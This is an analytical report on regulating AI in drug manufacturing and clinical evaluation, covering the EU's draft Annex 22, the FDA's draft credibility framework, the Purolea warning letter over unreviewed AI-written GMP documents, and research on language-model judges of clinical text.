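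The EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 about the most disputed part of the draft, its exclusion of language models from critical work. The first day was public, and the drafting group met alone on the second. The agency expected a report to follow, but its *Good manufacturing practice* page on the workshop gives no conclusions. The July 2025 draft therefore remains the published position, and its wording may change.

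### What the camera has to achieve

The draft applies to models that learned from data and have a critical use, meaning one that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In a hypothetical example, a factory fills glass vials with an injectable drug, cameras photograph each vial, and a neural network accepts or rejects it.

The company first describes the system's intended use, much as a trial sponsor defines a context of use. It lists the vial sizes, glass colours and liquids that the cameras will record, and all common and rare defects. It also lists anything that could cause the network to make errors, such as air bubbles that look like particles. An expert in the inspection process is responsible for this description, and the company must approve it before acceptance testing starts.

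The same expert also defines the acceptance criteria before the test. The camera must do at least as well as the inspectors it replaces, so the factory needs to know their error rate. Drapeau (2026) writes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations have never measured such an error rate. This factory could measure theirs by mixing vials with known defects into the inspectors' normal work.

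A single overall figure could still be misleading. Suppose the inspectors and the camera each examine the same 1,000 defective vials:

| Defect | Vials | Inspectors catch | Camera catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 900 | 720 (80%) | 855 (95%) |
| Crack | 100 | 90 (90%) | 70 (70%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 810 (81%) | 925 (92.5%) |

The camera catches more defective vials overall, but it misses 30 cracked ones, compared with the inspectors' 10. A crack can make an injection dangerous, while a scratch may be only cosmetic. The draft instructs companies to divide the inputs into subgroups where relevant, for instance by type and severity of defect, and allows different criteria for each. It does not explicitly require a model to match the old process in every subgroup. The final text should require this at least for defects that can injure patients.

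Each subgroup also needs enough test vials for "adequate statistical confidence", which the draft doesn't define. Suppose the company wants to be 95% confident that the camera catches at least 95% of cracks. Even if the camera misses none, the company needs 59 cracked vials, because a camera that catches exactly 95% would find all 59 about 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). To show with the same confidence that the camera catches at least 99%, the company would need 299.

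### Keeping the test vials separate

A company can keep its test data independent by collecting the test pictures after training has finished or by setting some aside from a larger pool before training starts. If it splits a pool, it needs the access log and restricted storage described earlier.

A further problem is that one vial can appear in many photographs. If the network trained on one picture of a cracked vial and was tested on another picture of the same vial, it could pass by recognising that particular crack. The draft therefore bars a company from using the same physical objects for training and for the final test, unless the features are independent. Finding enough cracked vials for both could be expensive, since a well-run factory produces few. Artificial pictures would be cheaper, but the draft advises against generated test data and requires a company that uses it to fully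 justify the choice.

The draft makes an exception for small organisations, letting staff who have seen the test data work on training if they do so with a colleague. The colleague can stop an engineer who photographed the defects from copying test pictures into the training set, but can't stop the engineer from using what they remember. Collecting new test vials after training would be safer.

The company must record how often it uses the test data, but the draft doesn't limit how often it may do so. Suppose it tests ten versions of the network on the same 59 cracked vials, and each version actually catches 94% of cracks. Each version has a 2.6% chance of catching all 59. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one version catches all 59 is about 23%. An inspector who sees a perfect result should therefore ask how many versions the company tested before it.

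The draft contains much less about training data. Many commenters wanted a separate section on training data and bias. This request came up in O'Connell's (2026) interview with Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*. Cuddy replied that companies want to know how to show that their training data are representative. Good test data would reveal many of the errors caused by unrepresentative training data, but only for the kinds of vial included in the test data.

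### Uncertain vials and heat maps

The network gives each vial a score, say from 0 for sound to 1 for defective. The company could accept vials below 0.1, reject those above 0.9 and mark the rest "undecided". If 2% of a batch of 50,000 vials fall in between, inspectors examine 1,000 by hand. The draft requires companies to set an appropriate threshold, but they need only consider the "undecided" option when confidence is very low. That option would not catch a cracked vial with a score of 0.05, so the company would also need to inspect a random sample of accepted vials.

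During testing, the company must record which features of the data contributed to each decision, where suitable techniques exist. Someone must review these features before the company approves the test results. For pictures, a heat map can colour the areas that most influenced the decision. If all the cracked vials in the training set came from one tray, the network may have learned to recognise the tray instead of the cracks, and the heat map would then colour the edge of the picture. A map centred on the crack is reassuring, but it does not prove that the network can tell a crack from a harmless mark in the same place.

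The draft requires heat maps and logged confidence scores for the test, but does not explicitly require the company to keep either for vials inspected later. If a hospital finds a cracked vial, an auditor might therefore be unable to tell whether the network had been nearly certain about it or close to the threshold.

### After the camera goes into use

Once the camera passes its tests, the company places the network, the equipment around it and the whole inspection process under change control. A new glass supplier counts as a change even if the software stays the same, because the vials are the system's input. The company must assess whether to test again and fully justify any decision not to. The client in Bhandari's column, whose software had rated problems at a packaging site too low, now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site missing from its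 training data.

The company also monitors drift. It checks whether performance has fallen, which requires vials whose true condition is known. For example, the factory could run a set of defective vials past the cameras at the start of each shift. The company also checks whether the inputs still resemble those in the description of intended use. A change in average brightness could reveal greener glass before the cameras start missing cracks.

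### When an inspector makes the final decision

The factory could instead let the camera advise an inspector, who decides about each vial. The draft then allows less testing of the model, but the company must define the inspector's responsibility, monitor their training and consistency as it would for any manual process, and keep records of the reviews. For the most critical work, the inspector may have to review every output. Bhandari considers the requirements for the inspector harder to meet, because most teams have more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

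The trade is risky because an inspector who does well on average may still miss most of the defective vials that the camera accepts, and a company that has tested the camera less does not know how many it accepts. The final annex could easily require companies to test the inspector and camera together, using defective vials that the camera accepts.

### Why the draft excludes language models from critical uses

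For critical uses, the draft allows only models that are static (locked) and deterministic. A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. Its output can still indicate uncertainty. For example, a network might give the same picture a score of 0.7 every time.

The draft does not explain these limits, but most of its other rules depend on them. If the network kept learning from the inspectors' corrections, the results of the test in March would no longer apply to the network in use in June. If it could accept a picture it had just rejected, a careless company could rerun rejected vials until they passed.

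The draft concludes from these two conditions that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". They can be used for other work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable, which the draft calls human-in-the-loop. For example, a model might summarise old reports of manufacturing problems for someone investigating a new one.

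The word "direct" makes this boundary less clear than it looks. A summary that omits the one relevant report has no direct effect on a vial, but it can lead the investigator to the wrong cause. Drapeau recommends defining such tasks narrowly, because a model that can find and summarise past reports may not be able to identify a cause.

### The case for rules based on risk

Drug companies object that the draft regulates AI by type of technology rather than by the harm an error could do. According to GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations*, a main theme of the consultation was that the guidance should not ban specific technologies, such as language models, outright. At the February meeting, industry associations asked the EMA to consider allowing language models even in critical applications, under a robust risk-based framework.

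One argument for this is that manufacturing already depends on processes that vary. Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* gives visual inspection as an example, and Drapeau mentions laboratory tests that use living cells. Companies measure the variation and set limits for it, and they could do the same with a language model by giving it each test case many times.

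Determinism is also a poor measure of safety, because a deterministic camera that misses a certain kind of crack will miss it every time. It does not make the whole process repeatable either. A vial photographed twice at slightly different angles could get two different results, just as some AIM-NASH scores changed when a laboratory scanned a slide again.

The comparison with human inspectors has limits. If a company installs one model on every line, all the lines share the same weakness, while inspectors tend to differ in theirs. A vendor may also replace the model without the company knowing, whereas the company knows when it replaces an inspector.

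Drapeau, who has sympathy for the industry's case, identifies four of the draft's controls that language models strain:

- A manufacturer cannot inspect the training data of a vendor's model, so it cannot show that the test cases were absent from them.
- A model's explanation of its answer is more generated text, and may not describe how it reached that answer.
- The probabilities that a model assigns to words do not measure whether a statement is true.
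- A vendor can change a hosted model on its own schedule.

The first problem is easier to solve than Drapeau suggests. The draft allows a company to collect test data after training ends, and a model cannot have trained on factory reports written later. The company would need new reports for each new version of the model. It could also solve the fourth problem by running a downloadable model on its own computers. The other two problems are harder to solve. In the study of translated side-effect reports described earlier, accurate translations had higher uncertainty scores on average than inaccurate ones, so an "undecided" threshold based on those scores could have sent the wrong cases to people.

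The regulators' published questions for the workshop best indicate their worries. The EMA asked how companies should manage risk where faults are hard to detect but could seriously affect patients. It asked how reliably guardrails can stop invented data or wrong recommendations, and whether they would still work after the underlying model changed. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

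These questions are still open. At the February meeting, regulators said they had no position yet on the industry's requests. In May, Cuddy told O'Connell that the drafting group had to decide whether the text could shift its focus from whether a model is deterministic to how it affects product quality and patients, and how a company can reduce the risk. The EMA agenda listed speakers from industry and professional associations for all six workshop topics, so the drafting group heard the case for change mainly from organisations whose members would benefit from it. The EMA had also invited academics and other regulators.

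Risk is the better basis for a rule, as the industry argues, but a risk-based rule needs evidence that the safeguards work, and so far there is little. The best guardrail result in the translation study came from only 20 cases. Until companies can show results from larger tests on manufacturing tasks, excluding language models from critical decisions is a reasonable default, provided that the final annex states what evidence would change that default.

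Drapeau proposes one way to produce such evidence, modelled on a test that makers of sterile drugs already use. In an aseptic process simulation, staff do their normal work with a growth medium in place of the drug, and the people and the process pass or fail together. A company could similarly test whether a particular reviewer, using a given version of a model for one defined task, notices a fabricated reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. The company would reassess if the reviewer's role, the model version or the task changed.

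This would address automation bias more directly than anything in the draft, but it would also be a lot of work. A factory with 30 reviewers and a vendor that updates its model four times a year might need 120 reassessments a year for a single task.

### Who is responsible for the camera

The draft makes process experts responsible for the intended use and the acceptance criteria, but it does not assign every duty. Many companies take their division of duties from GAMP, a series of voluntary guides from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE). In July 2025, ISPE published a GAMP guide on AI that builds on GAMP 5, its general guide to computerised systems.

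Under GAMP 5, the process owner, here the head of vial inspection, is responsible for ensuring that the system is fit for its intended use and complies with the rules. The quality unit is independent of the process owner and reviews or approves key documents, such as the test plan and results. This independence matters because the head of inspection may be under pressure to keep the production line moving. The supplier develops the system under its own quality controls and provides evidence about it. The manufacturer can rely on some of that evidence after assessing the supplier, but remains responsible for the system.

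Under the draft annex, the manufacturer must have the documentation and review it, even if the camera's supplier trained and tested the network. If a supplier treats its training methods as a trade secret, its product could therefore be unusable for critical work. Drapeau notes that the contract must give the manufacturer control over a vendor's changes before a procedure can include that control, and that the quality unit remains accountable for what it approves under any supplier agreement.

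Cloud services make these duties harder. One of the EMA's workshop questions was how manufacturers can stay aware of changes and remain able to audit independently when the AI runs on someone else's computers. A vial manufacturer can avoid much of the difficulty by buying a fixed version of the network that runs inside the factory and keeping its own set of defective vials to test any update before installing it.

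## The FDA's draft credibility framework and its first warning letter on AI in drug manufacturing

Drug companies want the EU to regulate AI according to the harm an error could do. The FDA proposed a similar approach six months before the draft of Annex 22 appeared, in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). This draft guidance does not rule out any type of model and describes how a company can show that a model is trustworthy for a particular task, but it only makes recommendations. The binding rules on drug manufacturing are much older, and in April 2026 the agency applied them to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan company that had used AI agents to write its manufacturing documents.

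### The seven steps

The draft covers models that produce information to support a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. These include the FDA's own decisions, such as whether to approve a drug, and steps that a company takes to comply with the FDA's rules, such as checking a batch before release. The draft defines credibility as trust in a model's performance for a particular context of use, established by collecting evidence. A company establishes it in seven steps:

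1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that bears on the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for showing that the model is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The ideas behind the first three steps come from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. The agency could also draw on experience, as its drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.

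### How the draft rates model risk

Model risk combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the model contributes to the answer compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be, taking its probability into account. The risk rises with either rating. The draft illustrates this with two invented drugs:

| Example | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
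|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A: a model alone decides who can go home after a dose | High | High | High |
| Drug B: a camera system checks every vial, and staff measure a sample | Low | High | Medium |

Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant spent 24 hours under observation in hospital after dosing. The sponsor now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send those at low risk home. The decision would be based on the model alone, so the model's influence is high. The consequence is also high, because a participant wrongly classed as low-risk could have the reaction at home, without proper treatment.

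Drug B is an injectable drug in multidose vials. An AI system examines pictures of every vial to check the fill level. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample of each batch before release. This second source of evidence lowers the model's influence, and the risk falls to medium.

The sample test does not change the decision consequence, because an underfilled vial is equally dangerous with or without a second test. Under the draft, companies should rate the consequence without considering how they use the model. The sponsor of Drug A could similarly lower the model's influence, for instance by keeping low-risk participants for six hours and sending home only those whose blood tests stayed normal.

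A second source of evidence helps only if it can catch the errors the model makes. Suppose a batch of Drug B has 50,000 vials and the manufacturer measures 20 of them. If a blocked nozzle underfills one vial in five, the sample has about a 99% chance of including at least one underfilled vial. If only 50 vials scattered through the batch are underfilled, the chance is 2%. The camera is almost the only safeguard against scattered faults, so rating its influence as high would be more accurate. The FDA could fix this in the final guidance by asking companies to rate influence separately for each important kind of error.

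The draft also does not specify how far human review lowers a model's influence, which depends on what the reviewer can change. For example, a pathologist who can reject an AIM-NASH score only when it is off by at least two points cannot correct one-point errors.

The ratings are not numerical and rest on expert judgement, so two companies could rate the same model differently. To address this, the FDA strongly encourages companies in the draft to discuss their risk assessment and proposed plan with the agency before running any tests.

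### From the plan to a decision about the model

The draft takes its two examples only as far as the third step, but Drug B can illustrate the remaining steps. In the plan, the manufacturer would describe the camera's AI model, the pictures used to train it and how people labelled them, and explain why those pictures represent normal production. Many commenters found this kind of detail about training data lacking in Annex 22.

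The manufacturer then describes the test, which should use pictures independent of the development data, such as pictures from different batches. The draft is less strict here than Annex 22, since a company may reuse some data if it justifies doing so. The plan also describes the reference method, which for Drug B might be weighing each vial, and summarises the method's accuracy. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together.

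Suppose that the test includes 300 underfilled vials and the camera catches 294 of them, or 98%. The draft asks for a confidence interval with every performance estimate, and here the 95% interval runs from about 95.7% to 99.3%. If the manufacturer had planned to show that the camera catches at least 97%, it has not succeeded. It now has five options under the draft:

- It can add other evidence, such as a larger sample test, so that less depends on the camera.
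- It can test more rigorously or add development data, such as more pictures of underfilled vials.
- It can add controls, such as weighing every vial that the camera finds hard to judge.
- It can change the modelling approach.
- It can reject or narrow the context of use, for example by using the camera only for clear glass.

The option to add other evidence needs the most scrutiny, because it can make an inadequate model acceptable without improving it. That is reasonable if the extra evidence catches what the model misses, but a larger sample would probably miss 50 scattered vials. If the manufacturer measured 200 vials instead of 20, it would have only an 18% chance of finding any of them.

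The draft calls for stricter acceptance criteria and more documentation for riskier models, but it sets no minimum for either. Some companies may keep their credibility reports and produce them only on request, for example during an inspection. The draft notes that companies generally do not submit their internal procedures for monitoring side effects, so the FDA might not see the evidence for a report-screening tool until the tool has been in use for years. Companies remain responsible for safety reporting "regardless of the technology utilized".

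### Monitoring after approval

Unlike Annex 22, the FDA's draft allows for models that adapt without human intervention. The agency asks companies to anticipate and evaluate those changes. A manufacturer would decide in advance which performance measures to track, how often to check them and what result would trigger a new test. It would keep the full plan at the factory and put a summary in its application to market the drug.

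When the model changes, the manufacturer assesses the effect and may have to repeat parts of the credibility plan. It reports to the FDA any changes that affect performance. It can also agree with the agency in advance on which changes need no prior filing. This could spare both sides a lot of paperwork, but they would have to predict which changes will be harmless. The mixed results of swapping one AI judge for another, described earlier, suggest that for language models such predictions would often be guesswork.

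The ten principles that the FDA published with the EMA in January 2026 follow the same logic. They make oversight depend on the context of use and model risk, and they call for scheduled monitoring and periodic re-evaluation to address problems such as drift. The two regulators' agreement on this approach should help companies that sell the same drug in both markets. But the principles are brief, set no schedule or performance limits, and did not settle the dispute over language models in Annex 22.

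### What is out of scope

The draft does not cover AI used to discover drugs. It also leaves out AI that only makes operations more efficient, such as by allocating staff or drafting a regulatory submission, as long as it does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. The draft does not address cybersecurity or when a model counts as a medical device.

The exemption for efficiency depends on the effect of the work, so the same program may be exempt in one case and not in another. A language model that tidies the prose of a submission is outside the framework's scope, but if it changes a dose while doing so, the company was wrong to treat the task as harmless. The FDA invites companies to ask if they are unsure whether the exemption applies.

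### Still a draft after a change of leadership

The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, according to the FDA's page on AI in drug development and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development*. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May 2026 after 13 months, and Kyle Diamantas became acting commissioner (EMARKETER, *Pharma companies prepare for FDA reset after Makary departure*). The chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer also left (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). These departures mainly raised doubts about the FDA's own use of AI. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official listed as a contact on the draft, told PharmaVoice that the policy on companies' use of AI had not changed and that she did not expect it to.

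The draft may also be harder to reverse because the FDA issued it through the formal process before Makary took office. Skadden's *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026) points out that the agency under Makary announced many major policies in press releases, journal articles and podcasts, and that a later administration can reverse such policies more easily than formal ones. Fakhouri said that the FDA appeared to be returning to the formal process, but that even the fastest guidance would probably take a year.

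The drug centre plans more guidance. In February it put AI in drug manufacturing on its 2026 guidance list, according to *FDA’s CDER agenda includes new guidance on digital health technologies* (Eglovitch, 2026). By July it had added a supplement on software assurance for AI systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations, according to *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026). The list does not commit the centre to publishing either. In November the FDA (2026) called a regulatory framework for AI a key priority. Its web page now calls the technology "super intelligence", the term federal agencies use under a recent executive order.

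### What happened at Purolea

Purolea made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including products labelled as relief for shingles and genital herpes. The FDA inspected its factory from 28 to 30 October 2025 and sent a warning letter on 2 April 2026. The letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), has a separate passage on the "inappropriate use" of AI.

Purolea told investigators that it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its procedures, its product specifications (the tests and limits a drug must meet), and its master production or control records (the instructions for making each batch). The public version of the letter blacks out some words after the mention of the agents, so outsiders cannot tell which AI product the company used.

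The investigators also found that Purolea had sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. Process validation means collecting evidence that a process reliably produces drugs that meet specifications. Purolea replied that it had not known about this requirement because the AI agent "never told you it was required", in the letter's words.

The FDA did not accept this as an excuse. It cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown* summarises as requiring a drug company's quality unit to review and approve all procedures and specifications. Purolea could use AI to write documents, but it had to check that they were accurate and complied with GMP. The FDA treated the failure to check as a violation in itself, and its letter does not identify any error in the AI-written documents.

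Purolea had stopped making drugs, but under the letter, if the company resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent. The legal basis is the part of federal drug law that treats a drug as adulterated if its maker does not follow GMP. A company that ignores the demand risks seizure of its products or a court injunction.

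This accountability came late for customers, because Purolea's unexpired products were still in distribution in April, five months after the inspection. The FDA asked how the company would verify that those products met specifications.

NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts the letter as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, although lawyers and consultants have described it as a first. The earlier ones concerned AI as a medical device, and Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) calls this the first about a company that used AI as a compliance tool.

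The letter does not mention the draft guidance. The FDA could act without the guidance because the rules on quality units already applied, regardless of what tool had written the documents.

### Were the AI findings secondary?

The AI passage is a small part of the letter, though it attracted most of the attention. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the factory, and a loading door that opened directly from the manufacturing area to the outdoors. Purolea had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. It had also not properly tested its ingredients, including some at risk of a type of contamination that has killed people in other countries.

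Nichols (2026), in *What the Purolea Warning Letter Really Means for AI in Medtech*, argues that these were the real problems and that the AI problems followed from them. In his view, Purolea had no working quality unit and used AI to fill the gap, so better AI would not have helped. Nichols has an interest in this conclusion because he works for a company that sells quality management software. But Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), made a similar point. She said that the FDA did not seem to object to AI drafting, and that nobody at the company knew enough about GMP to see that the AI was wrong.

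The inspection record offers some support for this view. Global Key Solutions' *FDA Inspection 1289272*, an entry in a commercial database, lists six rules that investigators cited after the inspection. The six include the rule on production and process controls but not 211.22(c), which the letter applies to the unreviewed AI documents. The FDA may therefore have added that charge when it wrote the letter.

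Nichols is right that Purolea would have been in serious trouble even without AI, since an inspector would have objected to the insects anyway. His argument is weaker on process validation. A company that knows it lacks expertise may hire a consultant or read the rules, but an AI agent that produces complete-looking documents can make that seem unnecessary. Hubmayr, in *What You're Not Told by AI*, sees automation bias here, because a professional-looking procedure gives no sign that something fundamental is missing. The letter doesn't show whether Purolea would have validated its process without the agent, though its other failures suggest it probably would not have.

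### What carries over to automated evaluators

Purolea used its AI for drafting and advice, not as a formal evaluator, so the case provides no evidence about how accurate automated evaluators are or how well isolation and audit work. The principle of company responsibility still applies to evaluators. A company that cannot blame an AI agent for a missing procedure is unlikely to succeed in blaming a camera for a cracked vial. The FDA's draft cites the same rule on quality units in its discussion of Drug B, and adds that the unit is ultimately responsible for the overall quality of the finished drug.

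The demand that a person clear "any output" is harder to apply to other uses of AI. If it covered every verdict of a vial camera, and an inspector spent three seconds on each picture, a batch of 50,000 vials would take almost 42 hours and the camera would save no labour. It would also conflict with the FDA's own example, in which software checks every vial of Drug B and staff measure only a sample. The letter was about AI that helps with GMP work such as writing procedures and specifications, and the demand makes most sense for that kind of work.

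The letter does not specify how much review the FDA requires, even for documents, a question raised in Epstein Becker Green's *FDA Warns Against Over-Reliance on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing*. But the draft guidance suggests that the effort should match the risk. An error in a master production record can affect every batch made from it, so a qualified person should read all of it before use. For an evaluator that gives thousands of verdicts a day, the quality unit could approve the acceptance criteria, the threshold and any changes, then regularly check a sample that includes items the software passed.

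Reviewing everything the agent wrote might not have caught Purolea's most basic mistake. If the rules require eleven procedures and an agent writes ten, a reviewer can read all ten carefully, find nothing wrong and still not notice that one is missing. To notice the gap, the reviewer needs a list of requirements that didn't come from the agent. The same problem arises with anything an automated evaluator doesn't flag, such as the side-effect reports that software leaves unflagged.

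The reviewer must also be able to recognise an error. In the letter, the FDA asks for an "authorized" person, but that person's signature provides little assurance if they know less about GMP than the agent's output appears to reflect. A company could test its reviewers by removing a required step from a document and seeing whether they notice.

### Contractors as extensions of the manufacturer

Many drug companies pay others to make, test or package their products. In its letter to Purolea, the FDA repeated that it regards such contractors as "extensions of the manufacturer". The drug's owner is responsible for its quality regardless of the terms of those contracts. If a contract laboratory used an AI judge to review test results and the judge missed a failure, the owner would still be accountable to the FDA for the product's quality, even if it didn't know the laboratory used an AI judge.

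Hubmayr concludes that a quality agreement between a drug company and its contractor is now incomplete if it does not mention AI. He suggests that companies ask where their contractors use AI, how they record human review and which changes to a model or its prompts lead to revalidation. These are sensible questions, and a right to audit the contractor's records would let the drug company check the answers.

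In the letter, the FDA lists production facilities, testing laboratories, packagers and labelers as examples of contractors. It does not say whether an AI supplier is one, and it assigns no duties to the maker of Purolea's agent. The drug company is responsible for the output whether or not the supplier counts as a contractor. But a company can visit a contract laboratory and ask the staff why they skipped a test, while the supplier of a general-purpose AI agent may not allow anything similar. That would leave more of the checking to the company's own quality unit.

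## Language models that grade clinical text

In its letter to Purolea, the FDA demanded that an authorised person clear anything an AI agent produces for GMP work. Hospitals that use language models to draft discharge summaries or answer patients' questions would struggle to follow such a rule, so researchers are testing AI judges that grade what other models write. So far, these judges have mostly been used to compare models in research. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) points out that hospital governance bodies may also rely on the scores when they choose a model. A judge that overrates a model could therefore lead a hospital to choose one that harms patients, even if nobody uses the judge in their care.

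### How an AI judge grades a text

A developer starts with a rubric, which lists the qualities to grade and explains what each score means. A rubric for discharge summaries might cover accuracy, completeness and clarity, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The developer puts the rubric into a prompt with the text to be graded, and often adds the source record, a few graded examples and instructions for formatting the reply. The model returns a score for each quality, sometimes with a short justification.

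Judges work in three main formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge grades one text at a time. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two texts. In pass-or-fail detection, it reports whether a text contains a defined fault, such as an error that could harm the patient.

A model that agrees closely with experts in one grading format may agree less in another. Pakull and colleagues tested six models that a hospital can run on its own computers, using German texts from one university hospital. The models' chance-corrected agreement with experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.87 when they scored summaries of medical reports, but only from 0.20 to 0.50 when they compared pairs of discharge summaries. Part of the gap may come from the texts, which differed between the two formats.

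The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy, in ways that are hard to predict. The review *Artificial Authority* describes an AI judge of medical answers whose average error, on a scale from 0 to 3, fell from 1.20 with a basic prompt to 0.94 with examples and 0.62 with detailed scoring guidelines. In the German study, detailed rules made pointwise scores less accurate for all six models, while graded examples helped three of them. No prompt improved any model's results in all three formats. A developer therefore has to test the exact prompt it will use, and should treat any later rewording as a change to the evaluator.

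A jury combines the verdicts of several models by averaging or majority vote, in the hope that their individual quirks cancel out. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a jury of ten models decided whether particular facts appeared in clinical summaries. Its kappa against the majority vote of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. When a different model had written the summaries, the jury's kappa was 0.75, only 0.02 higher than a single physician's on those summaries. These results are good, but the question was narrow, and a jury brought no measurable gain on the broader questions in the German study.

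### Two reviews with different tones

In their April 2026 review, Li, Akhtar and colleagues analysed 49 studies of AI judges in healthcare. The judges' agreement with experts was 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 on semi-structured tasks such as reports, and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning such as diagnosis.

The order is plausible, because it is easier to check whether a note lists the patient's medicines than whether a diagnosis makes sense. But the ranges mix several measures, including raw percentages not corrected for chance. For one of the four studies behind the highest range, the review reports "93.1% usable", which seems to describe the quality of the texts rather than agreement. The true gap between easy and hard tasks could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

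The review's findings about testing are more worrying. Thirteen of the 49 studies used no human validators, and the others used a median of three. Thirty-six did no bias testing, such as checking whether a judge favours longer answers or whichever answer comes first. None of the studies examined whether a judge's verdicts stayed stable over time.

By the review's main count, only one of the 49 studies tested demographic fairness. That study, MedHELM, is a collection of medical tests for language models that includes a benchmark on racial bias. However, its benchmarks test the models that answer the questions, not the judges that grade the answers, so it may be that none of the 49 studies properly tested whether a judge grades text about different groups of patients equally well.

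Only one study in the review described a system in production, and that system answers questions about genetics rather than handling patients' records. The review therefore contains no evidence from judges used in patient care. Companies already sell judges for checking clinical documentation and requests for insurance approval, but Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that the vendors rarely disclose their validation methods.

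A month later, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and was more favourable. It calls AI judges a promising way to evaluate healthcare AI at scale and reports moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings. Median raw agreement was 83% across 13 studies, median kappa was 0.78 across ten, and median correlation with expert scores was 0.69 across 13.

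The reviews differ mainly because they asked different questions. Li, Akhtar and colleagues counted the tests that researchers had left out, so a study with no validation made the field look worse. Li, Li and colleagues summarised the results of studies that had compared a judge with experts and reported one of three common measures. The groups for the three measures contain at most 36 of the 134 studies, since a study may appear in more than one group. Researchers whose judge did well are probably more likely to publish a clear agreement figure, so the medians may overstate how well judges agree with experts.

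The reviews' findings also depend on which studies they include. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found no study that examined whether judges took account of a patient's wider history. The larger review includes one in which a judge checked 13,290 statements from hospital summaries against patients' electronic records and agreed with experts on 89% of them. Such checking is easier than deciding whether a treatment suits the patient, but it is closer to clinical practice than grading a text on its own.

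The two reviews differ more in tone than in practical advice. Li, Li and colleagues also conclude that judges should not replace experts, and they give examples of good scores that dropped when the test conditions changed. One judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Another had a kappa of 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 on altered ones.

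Pakull and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a hospital replaced its expert panel with a judge. If the hospital used the judge that agreed best with the experts in each format, 57% of the pointwise ratings and 42% of the pairwise winners would change. The replacement would also miss 10% of the major and critical errors that clinicians had marked (95% interval 5% to 18%). That judge raised many false alarms. The least sensitive judge found only 13% of the errors. The best pointwise judge also tended to rate summaries as more accurate than the experts did, which is a dangerous kind of error.

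The German study left out the leading commercial models, and the most common judge in the larger review was GPT-4o, which is now old. Stronger models would probably do better, but they would still need a validation study.

### When the experts disagree

An AI judge can also score badly because the experts disagree with one another. For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians wrote specific criteria for each conversation, and the judge marks each criterion as met or not met. Li, Akhtar and colleagues report agreement of 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians and 0.57 to 0.71 between the model and physicians, where 1 is perfect agreement.

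In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) used a jury of three models and reported the figures given earlier, 0.47 for the jury's agreement with clinicians and 0.43 for agreement between clinicians. They concluded that the jury was a valid stand-in for clinicians, but the breakdown gives less support for this. The table also includes two older automated measures that compare a text with a reference answer: ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, and BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning.

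| Texts | Jury | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Between clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes (31) | 0.305 | 0.445 | 0.250 | 0.458 |
| Answers to patients (25) | 0.625 | 0.343 | 0.668 | 0.520 |
| All (56) | 0.474 | 0.361 | 0.441 | 0.426 |

On clinical notes, the jury did worse than the clinicians and worse than a program that looks for shared wording, although the April review found AI judges strongest on documentation. With 56 texts, the 95% interval for the jury's overall result runs from 0.10 to 0.69, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The published version of MedHELM, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), reports that 20 clinicians graded the texts and another 29 had checked the list of medical tasks. The April review gives the combined total of 49 clinicians.

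Li, Akhtar and colleagues treat disagreement between experts as a ceiling that no judge can exceed. There is a ceiling, but it is higher than the agreement between two doctors. Suppose that each doctor's score is the text's true quality plus a random personal error, and that the scores of any two doctors have a correlation of *r*. A perfect judge's correlation with the average of *n* doctors would be:

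highest possible correlation = √(*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*))

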